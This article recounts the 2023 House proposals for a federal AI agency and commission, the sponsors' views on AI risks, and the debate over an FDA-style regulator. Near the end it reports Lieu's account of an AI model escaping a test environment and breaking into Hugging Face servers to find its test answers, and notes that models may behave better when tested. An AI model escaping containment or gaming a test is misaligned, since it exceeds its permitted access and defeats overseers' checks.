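# The 2023 House proposals for a federal AI agency and a national AI commission

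## Congress and AI regulation at the start of 2023

The National AI Commission Act (H.R. 4223) was a bill in the United States House of Representatives to create a temporary 20-member commission to advise Congress on regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 20 June 2023 with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat. The idea came from Lieu's *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (2023), a New York Times opinion piece published on 23 January. In it he called for a new federal agency whose main job would be to make and enforce rules for AI. He did not believe Congress would agree to one straight away, so he proposed that a commission first advise on how to build it. The bill died without a committee vote.

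At the start of 2023, Republicans had a majority in the House, Democrats had a narrow one in the Senate, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president. Selvin (2023) remarked in *Congressman Ted Lieu*, a profile for a University of California, Los Angeles, magazine, that House Democrats had little power. Lieu, a House Democrat, could introduce bills, but he needed Republican cooperation to pass them in the House.

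### The three sponsors

Lieu came to the United States from Taiwan at age three. He studied computer science at Stanford and law at Georgetown, served on active duty as an Air Force lawyer, and sat on the Torrance city council and then for nine years in the California legislature before entering the House in 2015. By 2023 he was vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus. He described himself as one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree, and a 2023 profile in TIME gave the same count, out of 535. Selvin counted four members with a computer science "background", a looser test.

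Lieu was also new to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, the committee that mattered most for his plans. In January 2023 the law firm Akin Gump noted his appointment to it in *Introduction of First-Ever AI-Generated Federal Legislation* (2023). He also served on the Judiciary and Foreign Affairs Committees, according to the biographical note in *Artificial Intelligence* (Lieu, 2024), a reprint of his op-ed in the magazine *Congressional Digest*. He had some experience of writing AI law. In 2022 he had introduced a bill on police use of facial recognition, which he and his staff had spent more than two years preparing with privacy and technology experts.

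Buck, a conservative Republican on the Judiciary Committee, was known in technology policy for criticizing the largest technology companies. The Fox News article *GOP Rep. Ken Buck warns Congress is 'behind' on AI* (Elkind, 2023) described him as a leader on Congress's response to Big Tech and reported his complaint that Congress was moving "too slow" on AI. Eshoo represented part of Silicon Valley, sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and co-chaired the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in the subject. She cited her caucus post in the press release announcing the bill, *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023).

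### Agencies and commissions

A regulatory agency is a permanent part of the government with legal power over people and companies outside it. Congress passes a statute that sets the agency's task and leaves the detailed rules to the agency's staff, partly because they have technical knowledge that legislators lack. Those rules can have the force of law, as *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains in a report from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research office. An agency must normally publish a draft rule and take public comments, typically for at least 30 days. It then publishes the final rule with its responses to the comments, and in most cases must wait another 30 days before the rule takes effect. A court can throw out a rule that is arbitrary or goes beyond the statute, and Congress can repeal a rule. Lieu had in mind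 an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines.

A congressional commission has no such power. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* defines one as a temporary body that Congress establishes to give advice or, in some cases, to organise a commemoration. Members of Congress choose at least some of the people who sit on it, and it reports to Congress. CRS counts more than 170 of these bodies since 1989. Most finish by writing a report, and Congress is usually free to ignore its recommendations. Some have had less than six months to report and others three years or more, and their costs have ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to over $10 million. They also vary in size, and the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had 80 full-time paid staff.

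A body's name does not reliably show whether it regulates or advises. The Federal Trade Commission is a regulatory agency with permanent staff and enforcement powers, while some advisory commissions are called boards, panels or task forces. An advisory commission's recommendations can also have practical effect. Five times, Congress asked a commission to list military bases for closure and considered the list under special fast-track procedures, which spared members a fight over each base. Congress had already sought advice on AI in this way from the National Security Commission on AI, which delivered its final report in 2021. Later defence acts contained provisions to carry out some of its recommendations, as Harris (2023) records in *Artificial Intelligence*, a CRS survey for members of the new Congress.

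### How a House bill becomes law

Any member of the House can introduce a bill. The Speaker, on the advice of the chamber's nonpartisan parliamentarian, then refers it to the committee or committees that cover its subject, and many bills get no further. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* notes that committees receive far more bills than they could examine in detail. The chair, who always comes from the majority party, has the main say over which ones receive attention. The committee can hold a hearing, at which invited witnesses discuss the proposal, but need not. To advance, a bill normally needs a markup, a meeting at which the committee's members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full House.

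A bill that clears its committee is not guaranteed a floor vote, because the majority party's leaders largely decide what the House takes up. They bring up most bills under a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds majority to pass. For other bills, the House usually adopts special terms for debate and can then pass them by a simple majority.

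A bill that passes the House goes to the Senate, where a minority can prolong debate on most bills unless three-fifths of the senators, usually 60, vote to limit it. Sponsors often arrange for a matching bill, called a companion bill, in the other chamber so that both can start work at once. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, was to introduce one for the Commission bill. Both chambers must still pass the same text before it can go to the president, who then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

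A bill must become law within the two-year Congress in which it is introduced. Otherwise it expires, and the next Congress does not resume work on it (Library of Congress, 2020). For anything Lieu introduced in 2023, the deadline was the end of the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025.

### Federal rules for AI in January 2023

Lieu wrote that the country had "virtually zero regulation" of AI. He was about right if regulation means binding federal rules for private AI developers in general. Harris reported in August 2023 that the United States had yet to enact any law that broadly regulated the technology. Congress had passed many laws on AI, but nearly all of them were about the government's own research and its own use of AI.

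The largest AI law Congress had passed by the start of 2023 was the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It set up an office and an interagency committee to coordinate federal work on AI, created an advisory committee, and directed several science agencies to support research. In other acts, Congress required federal agencies other than the Defense Department to keep inventories of how they used AI, and ordered AI training for the officials who buy technology. None of these laws set safety standards that a company had to meet before releasing an AI product.

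Companies that used AI were still subject to the general laws of their own industries, and regulators could apply those laws to AI products. Under this sectoral approach, Congress leaves AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. To make the approach more orderly, the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the work of federal agencies for the president, issued ten principles in November 2020 for the oversight of AI outside government. It also told agencies to submit plans listing their legal authority over AI and any rules they were considering. Few agencies appear to have published full answers, according to Harris, so more than two years later people outside the government could not easily tell how far existing powers reached.

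Members of Congress had proposed stronger measures, such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which would have required the Federal Trade Commission to make certain organisations assess the effects of their automated decision systems, including those that used AI. The act did not pass. The Congressional Research Service found at least 75 bills from the 2021–22 Congress that focused on AI or contained AI provisions, six of which became law.

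The closest thing to a general federal standard was the AI Risk Management Framework, a guidance document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. Congress had asked for it in the 2020 act. Work began in 2021, well before AI image generators and chatbots made headlines, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI* (2023). NIST's scientists spent 15 months on it, published two drafts, and gathered comments from more than 240 interested parties, according to IAPP's *US NIST publishes AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*. It is meant for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, and it divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation first decides who is responsible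 for AI risk, then works out what could go wrong in a particular use and for whom, then tests for those problems, and then acts on the results.

NIST's Risk Management Framework is guidance "for voluntary use", according to the agency's announcement, which Dark Reading published as *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The final version came out on 26 January 2023, three days after Lieu's op-ed, so he was writing about the second draft. He praised the draft but complained that its suggestions were nonbinding and came with no way to enforce them, which was also true of the final version. By the autumn, Selvin reported, Lieu thought a good first step would be for Congress to adopt NIST's standards in law.

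### From ChatGPT to the Commission bill

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, to the public in November 2022. Developers train such models on huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, until they can answer typed requests in fluent prose. The underlying methods were several years old, but Harris described public access to such a tool as new, and very many people used it. Teachers began to argue over whether it belonged in the classroom, and some school systems blocked it. Harris wrote that these advances and the variety of uses for AI had renewed the debate over appropriate limits on the technology.

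By June 2023, less than six months into the new Congress, members had introduced at least 40 bills that focused on AI or included provisions about it. None had become law. Members were introducing these bills at roughly twice the monthly rate of the previous two years, though this comparison is rough because they tend to reintroduce old bills early in a new Congress. But some subjects were new, such as proposals to make people disclose when they had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

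Some members also demonstrated ChatGPT in public. Lieu opened his op-ed with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, and told readers so in the next paragraph. In the same week Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, read a one-minute speech on the House floor that ChatGPT had written in support of a joint AI research centre with Israel. Roll Call covered both men in *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023).

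On 26 January Lieu introduced a resolution, H.Res. 66, that ChatGPT had drafted. He told the program that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for a "comprehensive congressional resolution generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), called the resolution the first legislation in the history of Congress written by an AI. Lieu told TIME that he had not needed to edit it.

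*Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), a 168-word resolution, begins by stating that AI could greatly improve people's lives, that it is advancing rapidly, and that Congress has a responsibility to ensure that its development is safe and ethical and that its benefits are widely shared. In the one operative sentence, the House supports "Congress focusing on AI" for those purposes. The text does not contain the word "regulate" or mention an agency or a commission. Press accounts made the resolution sound stronger than it was. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, wrote that it would direct the House to look at AI regulation, and TIME presented it as support for regulating AI.

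H.Res. 66 could not have changed the law even if the House had adopted it. It was a simple resolution, which one chamber uses to state an opinion or settle its internal business. The Congressional Research Service explains in *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* that such statements of opinion do not go to the president and have no legal force. Lieu told Spectrum News, for *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023), that he wanted to encourage Congress to better understand what AI is and how people can use it, for good and for bad.

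The legislation Lieu had promised in the op-ed took another five months. In April, he and colleagues from both parties introduced a separate bill to bar the use of federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The Commission bill followed on 20 June. The House referred it the same day to the Science Committee, which had also received H.Res. 66 in January (U.S. House of Representatives, *National AI Commission Act*, 2023). Lieu was the only one of the bill's three sponsors on that committee.

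## What Lieu, Buck and Eshoo feared from AI

Lieu, Buck and Eshoo agreed that Congress needed expert advice on AI, but had different worries. In his op-ed, Lieu wrote mostly about harms AI had already caused, such as car crashes and discrimination. Buck talked about national security and the power of large technology companies. Eshoo had written to the White House in 2022 about AI models that anyone could download and misuse.

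Each of them also supported some measure against catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Lieu and Buck wrote a bill on nuclear weapons, Eshoo wrote one on engineered diseases, and Lieu signed a public statement about extinction. But none of them mentioned extinction or mass death when they announced the Commission bill.

### The harms in Lieu's op-ed

ChatGPT wrote the op-ed's first description of AI's harms. Lieu had asked it for an attention-grabbing opening to a piece in favour of regulating AI. It described autonomous weapons roaming the streets, biased AI systems making decisions about people's lives, and hackers using AI to launch devastating cyberattacks. Lieu wrote that this was a compelling argument that "reflected my views on A.I." However, he had asked for something dramatic and endorsed the paragraph in general terms, and he did not return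 to autonomous weapons or cyberattacks in the rest of the piece.

Lieu's own examples were more ordinary, starting with harm he called "merely disruptive". Teachers and newspaper editors might struggle to tell whether a person or a program had written a text, and deepfake technology could produce realistic photographs and videos.

Lieu next described harm that "could be deadly". His example was a Tesla that stopped suddenly in San Francisco's Yerba Buena Tunnel at Thanksgiving in 2022, apparently because its "full self-driving" feature had malfunctioned. The stop caused a multi-car crash that injured nine people. Lieu acknowledged that the exact cause was still uncertain. He also wrote briefly, without naming a case, that social media algorithms had helped to radicalise foreign terrorists and domestic white supremacists.

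Lieu wrote most about facial recognition. He said the systems police use are less accurate for people with darker skin, so they may lead officers to the wrong person. He also wrote that the Los Angeles Football Club used the technology for its team and staff, and that Madison Square Garden used it to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing the company. These private uses raise a separate problem, the tracking of people, which more accurate systems would make worse. Lieu warned of a surveillance state in which both the government and companies could know where people were and what they were doing.

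Of Lieu's examples, the Tesla crash was an apparent malfunction, and the others were about how people and companies use AI. None involved human extinction or loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. He did warn of a "dystopian future", but he blamed it on a lack of regulation. He wanted a dedicated AI agency partly because the harms were so varied, and he thought Congress could not pass a separate law for every use.

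### The ocean and the lake

By the summer of 2023 Lieu had begun to sort AI by the kind of harm it could do. The Beverly Hills Courier reported that he described three "buckets" in a talk to the city's Rotary Club on 14 August: AI that can destroy the world, AI that can kill individuals, and AI that harms society. At a Washington Post event in September, he used the same categories for the AI that lawmakers might want to think about. FedScoop's *Congressional AI Caucus leader Ted Lieu says most AI should not be regulated* recounts that he compared this AI to a small lake, and the AI that lawmakers do not care about to a large ocean.

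Lieu placed most AI in the ocean, and his example was a smart toaster that makes better bagels. In the op-ed, he also contrasted a toaster with an autonomous car that can travel at over 100 miles per hour. The contrast shows that he drew the line based on what could happen when a product failed, not how sophisticated its software was.

In Beverly Hills, Lieu's example of AI that can destroy the world was a system that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. He told the same audience that AI was a tool, not a person and not sentient, and that people could use tools for good or bad purposes. So the world-ending danger he described in 2023 came from people deciding to give a machine too much authority, not from a machine taking authority for itself.

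Lieu saw the risk of AI killing individuals mostly in moving objects, such as planes, trains and cars. He said that faulty AI in cars had already killed people. He proposed giving the agencies that oversee these fields more staff who understood AI, which would have kept and strengthened the sectoral approach.

Lieu found AI that harms society the hardest kind to regulate. His examples, as MeriTalk quoted them, were "unfair monetization", hiring algorithms that discriminate by race or gender, and facial recognition that is less accurate for darker skin. He said only that such harm was "much harder to figure out". FedScoop paraphrased him as saying that this kind of AI can harm parts of society "subjectively".

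His examples help explain the difficulty. Nearly everyone would count a fatal crash as a harm, and investigators can usually examine the wreck. Discrimination by a hiring algorithm may become visible only across thousands of applications, and people disagree about what a fair result would be. Facial recognition can also be both useful and discriminatory. Lieu called the technology "really amazing", but argued that using it nationwide would be a "huge equal protection violation" because it would misidentify minorities more often. Equal protection is the constitutional guarantee that government will treat people equally under the law.

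Almost all of Lieu's examples in the op-ed fit the categories of AI that kills individuals or AI that harms society. None clearly fit the category of AI that can destroy the world. Between the op-ed and the Rotary Club talk, he introduced the nuclear bill and signed the statement on extinction.

### The extinction statement

Lieu signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The one-sentence statement calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press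 Release*.

Lieu was "apparently the only elected official" to have signed by 20 June, according to *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2023), a news report on his website. He is the only serving legislator among the first 50 names, which also include Audrey Tang, who held an appointed post as Taiwan's digital minister at the time. The full list is longer, so these names are consistent with the claim but don't prove it.

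Lieu's signature is good evidence that he considered extinction from AI a serious subject for governments. It is weaker evidence of what he expected to happen, because people with very different views could sign a statement that gives no probability, does not explain how AI might cause extinction, and proposes no policy.

He did not use it as an argument for the Commission bill three weeks later. In the announcement he said that AI could cause "significant harm" without regulation, and that the bill would promote technological progress while keeping Americans safe. Lieu's office published ten endorsements with the announcement, and only one compared AI to a global catastrophe. In it, Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, said the dangers of increasingly powerful AI were comparable in magnitude to those of nuclear weapons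 and pandemics. Other supporters wrote about consumers, workers, democracy and innovation. The bill could attract all of them because they did not have to agree on which danger was the most serious.

### The nuclear launch bill

Lieu and Buck had already worked together on one catastrophic risk, that AI could launch nuclear weapons. Buck told Colorado Public Radio that Lieu approached him on the House floor with the idea of a law to prevent this. The two men had entered Congress in the same year, and each had been president of his party's group of new members. They introduced the bill on 26 April 2023 with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, introduced a companion bill.

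The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would have barred the government from spending federal money on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, unless the system was under "meaningful human control". The sponsors took their definition of an autonomous weapons system from a Defense Department directive, which covers any weapons system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Meaningful human control meant that people controlled the selection and engagement of targets and the time, place and manner of the weapon's use.

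The ban applied to systems that could act without the people making these decisions, and would still have allowed AI to gather or analyse information for them. The sponsors also included a separate, non-binding provision that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The sponsors wrote in the bill's findings that a large-scale nuclear war would kill millions of people and lead to firestorms, radioactive fallout, failed harvests and "catastrophic climate results". They described no comparable disaster in their announcement of the Commission bill.

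The ban would have put existing policy into law. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Defense Department committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on AI had also recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Buck wanted a statute because a future administration could change the policy without Congress.

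Two years later Lieu linked the bill to the unpredictability of AI. In *California lawmaker Ted Lieu discusses AI regulation and legislative efforts* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2025), an article about a podcast interview, he said of large language models that "we don't actually know how these [models] work." He pointed to their tendency to "hallucinate", or give fluent answers that are false. Such errors are tolerable in many uses but not in nuclear command. When he introduced the bill, he had argued more generally that AI was moving fast and that Congress had to protect future generations from potentially devastating consequences.

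In the nuclear bill, unlike the Commission bill, Lieu and Buck were willing to ban one use of AI immediately, without waiting for experts to study it. They could describe the prohibited act in a few lines, it concerned only the government, and official policy already ruled it out, none of which was true of hiring algorithms or facial recognition.

Despite the agreement, Congress did not pass the bill. The American Institute of Physics' record, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors for the House bill and no action after its introduction. Markey also offered an amendment based on the bill in the Senate, according to Fox News.

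### Buck on security and Big Tech

On nuclear weapons, Buck mostly feared accidents and the loss of human judgement. He mentioned science fiction films in which AI takes over and fights wars, and said that a person, "probably more than one", should make these decisions. But he did not oppose military AI in general. When the nuclear bill came out, MeriTalk quoted him as saying that AI could be appropriate for national security, but that using it to deploy nuclear weapons without a human chain of command was "reckless, dangerous".

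He was less specific when he announced the Commission bill. He said it was "possible that AI poses a great risk for our national security", but didn't name an enemy, a weapon or how it might happen. In the same statement he said that AI held tremendous opportunity for individuals and the economy. He wanted Congress to hear from experts before the government acted, which suggests he was not yet sure how large the risk was.

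Buck's concern was who would control AI, and it would remain even if every AI product worked as its developer intended. He told Colorado Public Radio that the government had failed to oversee the growth of Big Tech, and that two or three giants had accumulated huge wealth while stifling innovation. He wanted AI companies to compete "for the best outcomes".

Buck also feared that Congress would pass one AI law, declare the job finished and stop paying attention. In Fox News' *GOP Rep. Ken Buck discusses push for new AI commission*, he said that Congress had taken a few years to decide what it wanted to do about the early internet but had then failed to follow up every year, so it had missed chances to avoid some of the problems that appeared 20 years later.

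Buck and Lieu both wanted to keep AI under human control, but Buck's public case did not include the social harms at the centre of Lieu's op-ed. Buck did not raise discrimination or civil rights in his statements announcing the two bills.

### Eshoo on unsafe releases and biosecurity

Eshoo had warned about AI before ChatGPT was released. In September 2022 she wrote to the president's national security adviser and the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions. Stability AI had released it on 22 August. In the letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she called this an "unsafe release".

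Eshoo objected to how Stability AI had released its image generator. OpenAI offered a similar one, DALL-E 2, but blocked some kinds of request. Stability AI published its model as open-source software, so people could run it on their own computers and change the code. The software included a tool to detect and block offensive images, but Eshoo wrote that users could easily get around it. Nobody could know how many illegal or dangerous images they had made in private.

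Eshoo cited misuse that had already happened, including images of violently beaten Asian women and pornography of real people. She thought users had probably made sexual images of children too. She also listed propaganda and disinformation. She held the company responsible because it knew or should have known what would happen, and quoted its chief executive telling users to make offensive material on their own hardware.

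Eshoo asked the officials to use any powers they had, including export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technical information to other countries. To justify this, she compared AI to nuclear technology, which can produce both energy and "horrible atrocities", though she did not claim that an image generator was as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, still thought the reaction excessive and responded with *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022).

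On 18 October 2022, Eshoo wrote to the White House again, this time about biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous biological agents. She warned that someone could easily use the AI models that design molecules for new medicines to design lethal ones instead, according to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI*. She described this mass-casualty danger three months before Lieu's op-ed.

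On 18 July 2023, four weeks after the Commission bill, Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023). It would have required the federal health official in charge of emergency preparedness to assess whether people could use AI, deliberately or by accident, to develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons. The bill listed open-source models and large language models as examples of such AI. It also suggested monitoring "global biological catastrophic risks", which it defined as events that could bring sudden, extraordinary loss of life and lasting damage to governments, economies and societies.

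This bill would have required officials to assess how serious the danger was and include a summary in the national health security strategy. Unlike the nuclear bill, it contained no ban. The House sent it to a health subcommittee on 21 July, the last step shown in LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*.

In the same month, Eshoo and Markey introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which dealt with the manufacture of genetic material. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security applauds the introduction of 2 critical bills* (2023) explains that the act aimed to reduce the risk of people making viruses with do-it-yourself equipment. Controls on manufacturing can help even if a dangerous design is freely available, because the design is of little use to an attacker who cannot make it.

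Eshoo's position on open models later became more complicated. In August 2024 she and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that openness was critical to the safety and transparency of AI. They argued that the bill concentrated on "speculative misuse" instead of demonstrable harms such as scams and non-consensual pornography. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that Eshoo and seven other members of Congress had also written to Governor Gavin Newsom to complain that the bill focused on the most extreme harms imaginable and neglected deepfakes and disinformation.

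Eshoo's position changed only partly. In 2022 she wanted the government to consider restricting open releases, while in 2024 she defended them against a state law. In both years she treated pornography and disinformation as urgent problems. She and Lofgren did not dismiss the risk of biological or chemical weapons, but they preferred to address it through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them, as the gene synthesis bill did. They doubted that the technical standards and tests for AI models were good enough to support a restrictive law.

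### Lieu's fears in 2026

Lieu was still using the language of his op-ed three and a half years later. At a conference on 15 July 2026, he said "I am still freaked out by AI" and that it had advanced much faster than he had thought possible, according to *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

By then Lieu was worried about loss of control, which had been absent from his examples in 2023. On 23 July he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns of the most powerful AI systems. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), he said that such systems could "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention". His main concern was now AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in the world as well as answering questions.

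In August, Lieu (2026) explained his fears in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*. He described an OpenAI model that had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said the model had no malice and was looking for the answers to its test. He thought this made the incident more frightening, because an agent could do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

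Lieu compared giving an AI agent a task to sending his son to buy a gallon of milk with $4. If the price had gone up to $5, his son would come home without milk rather than rob a bank for the extra dollar. Lieu did not trust an AI agent to have the same common sense.

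## The argument for a dedicated federal AI agency

Lieu argued for a dedicated AI agency in three short paragraphs of the op-ed. He wrote that Congress could not regulate AI one use at a time, that an agency would be quicker and more expert, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows the government can regulate something it does not fully understand. These are good reasons for Congress to leave the detailed rules to experts, but weaker reasons for putting those experts in one new agency.

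### Why Lieu wanted an agency

Lieu cited his own bill on police use of facial recognition, which covered only one use of AI. After more than two years of preparation, he still expected to need more time to find enough support to pass it. He concluded that it would be "virtually impossible for Congress to pass individual laws" for every use.

One bill is weak evidence, especially on a subject as contentious as policing. But very few of the AI bills introduced in Congress in 2021 and 2022 became law, which supports his argument.

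Congress could instead pass one general law and leave existing regulators to apply it in their own fields, without writing a separate law for every use or creating a new agency. Lieu's experience suggests that Congress needs to delegate the details, whether to a new agency or to existing ones.

Lieu claimed that an agency is "nimbler than the legislative process", has expert staff, and can reverse its own mistakes. An agency can usually act faster than Congress because it does not need majorities in both chambers to make a rule, but it can still take a long time. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023) would have created a regulator for online platforms. An expert council would have voted on a proposed rule 180 to 360 days after starting work, and the regulator would then have taken public comments for 45 to 90 days. The regulator could therefore have decided only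 after seven to 15 months, which is slow for AI but still quicker than Lieu's facial recognition bill.

Michael Bennet, the Colorado Democrat who sponsored the platform bill, shared Lieu's view of expertise. In a 2023 interview for Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic*, he said senators would not have "any idea, any clue" what to do. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, told the same podcast that Congress could manage. If it could not deal with complex technology, he said, "it should shake everyone's faith in representative government". He said members who know a subject advise the others, as pharmacists in the House do on pharmacy bills.

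A pharmacist in Congress, to use Obernolte's example, can help write a good law on medicines but cannot review the trial results for every new drug. An agency's advantage is clearest in this continuing work. Bennet also shared Buck's worry that Congress would pass one law and then stop paying attention.

An agency can correct a mistake without a new statute, though it normally has to follow the same public procedure to repeal a rule as to make one. Reversing a decision about a product can be harder with AI than with medicines. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of a model such as Stable Diffusion, the image generator Eshoo complained about in 2022.

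### The comparison with the FDA

Lieu pointed out that the way molecules interact with millions of different people is also complicated and poorly understood, and that Congress still created the FDA to regulate medicines. He used the FDA only as a precedent for setting up an agency. He did not say that companies should need the government's permission to release an AI product, and he left the choice of standards to the Commission.

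Many people who call for an "FDA for AI" mean approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines this as a system in which a company cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on safety experiments. The paper proposes applying this system to the most advanced AI models. The Federal Aviation Administration uses the same approach.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how the FDA approves medicines. A company develops a molecule and tests it on animals. It then tests the drug on healthy people in Phase I trials to check for basic toxicity, and on patients in Phase II and III trials to check whether it is safe and effective. The FDA follows these trials on roughly the same schedule as the company. The company then submits a very large application with its trial results and manufacturing data, and the FDA decides whether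 the drug can be sold. After approval, the agency can still require more trials, ask for new warnings on the label, inspect factories or withdraw the drug.

The FDA can demand extensive evidence because it controls access to the market. A company that expects to submit more drugs also has reason to stay on good terms with the agency. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that technology companies lack a similar motive to obey the law. Rich firms can budget for fines each year as a normal cost.

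The FDA can regulate a drug even if nobody fully understands how it works in the body. Trials show how many patients recovered and how many suffered liver damage, which may be enough for a decision. That supports Lieu's point, but the FDA relies on having a defined product and good tests for the harms that matter.

### Testing AI like a drug

General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, is hard to test in this way. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but people can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to other software. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter the model's risks, so a regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. The company that deploys a model may also not be the one that developed it, and may know much less about how it was built.

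Regulators know roughly what to look for in a new drug. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades and can estimate how likely it is. It is not clear that anyone can reliably estimate the probability of the worst outcomes from general-purpose AI, or even list them all. Red-teaming, a common test in which people deliberately try to make a model behave badly, tends to cover dangers that people have already imagined. Bank stress tests have the same limitation, and those run before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced AI model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use, which is not a problem with drugs.

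Approval before sale may also come too late. A failed drug on a laboratory shelf poses little danger to the public, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test. To prevent such accidents, a regulator might have to control how companies train and test their models, as well as whether they can sell them.

Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Training the most advanced models requires large data centres, which regulators may be able to detect, and costs so much that only a few companies may be able to afford it. Tests may also improve, just as the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental design.

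Even the FDA does not always get the evidence it asks for. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the new drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

AI built for a single purpose is easier to test than a general-purpose model. A self-driving car has a manufacturer and a defined task, and its crashes are an obvious harm to measure. But cars already have a federal safety regulator, and the FDA already regulates medical devices. The comparison with the FDA is therefore less convincing for general-purpose models, which have no regulator, than for products that already have one.

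### The 1938 drug law

Lieu discussed the FDA again in a TEDx talk in Los Angeles, which his office publicised in *REP LIEU TEDX TALK* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2025). He said the modern FDA dated from the 1930s, after an unregulated medicine containing antifreeze had killed more than 100 people. He called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible and urged Congress to take a "proactive approach".

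In 1937, an improperly prepared antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide fatally poisoned people. Many of the dead were children, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. In 1938, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

The story is a good argument for testing dangerous products early, but it is less useful as a precedent for what Lieu wanted in 2023. Giving new powers to an existing agency, as Congress did with the FDA in 1938, is closer to what supporters of the sectoral approach recommend. Congress also acted only after a disaster, while Lieu was asking it to act before one.

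The cause of the deaths was also unusually clear, because a single product was responsible. Discrimination by hiring algorithms, by contrast, may never produce one event that forces Congress to respond.

### Leaving AI to existing regulators

Critics of a dedicated AI agency say that existing regulators can already deal with most uses of AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, made this case to a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024). He noted that agencies can recall products, punish deceptive business practices and enforce civil rights laws, including when AI is involved. By his count, the federal government had 2.2 million civilian workers in 436 departments, and he wanted Congress to give them a chance before adding another bureaucracy. He argued that the United States had never needed a "Federal Computer Commission" because older laws and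 agencies had dealt with computers and the internet.

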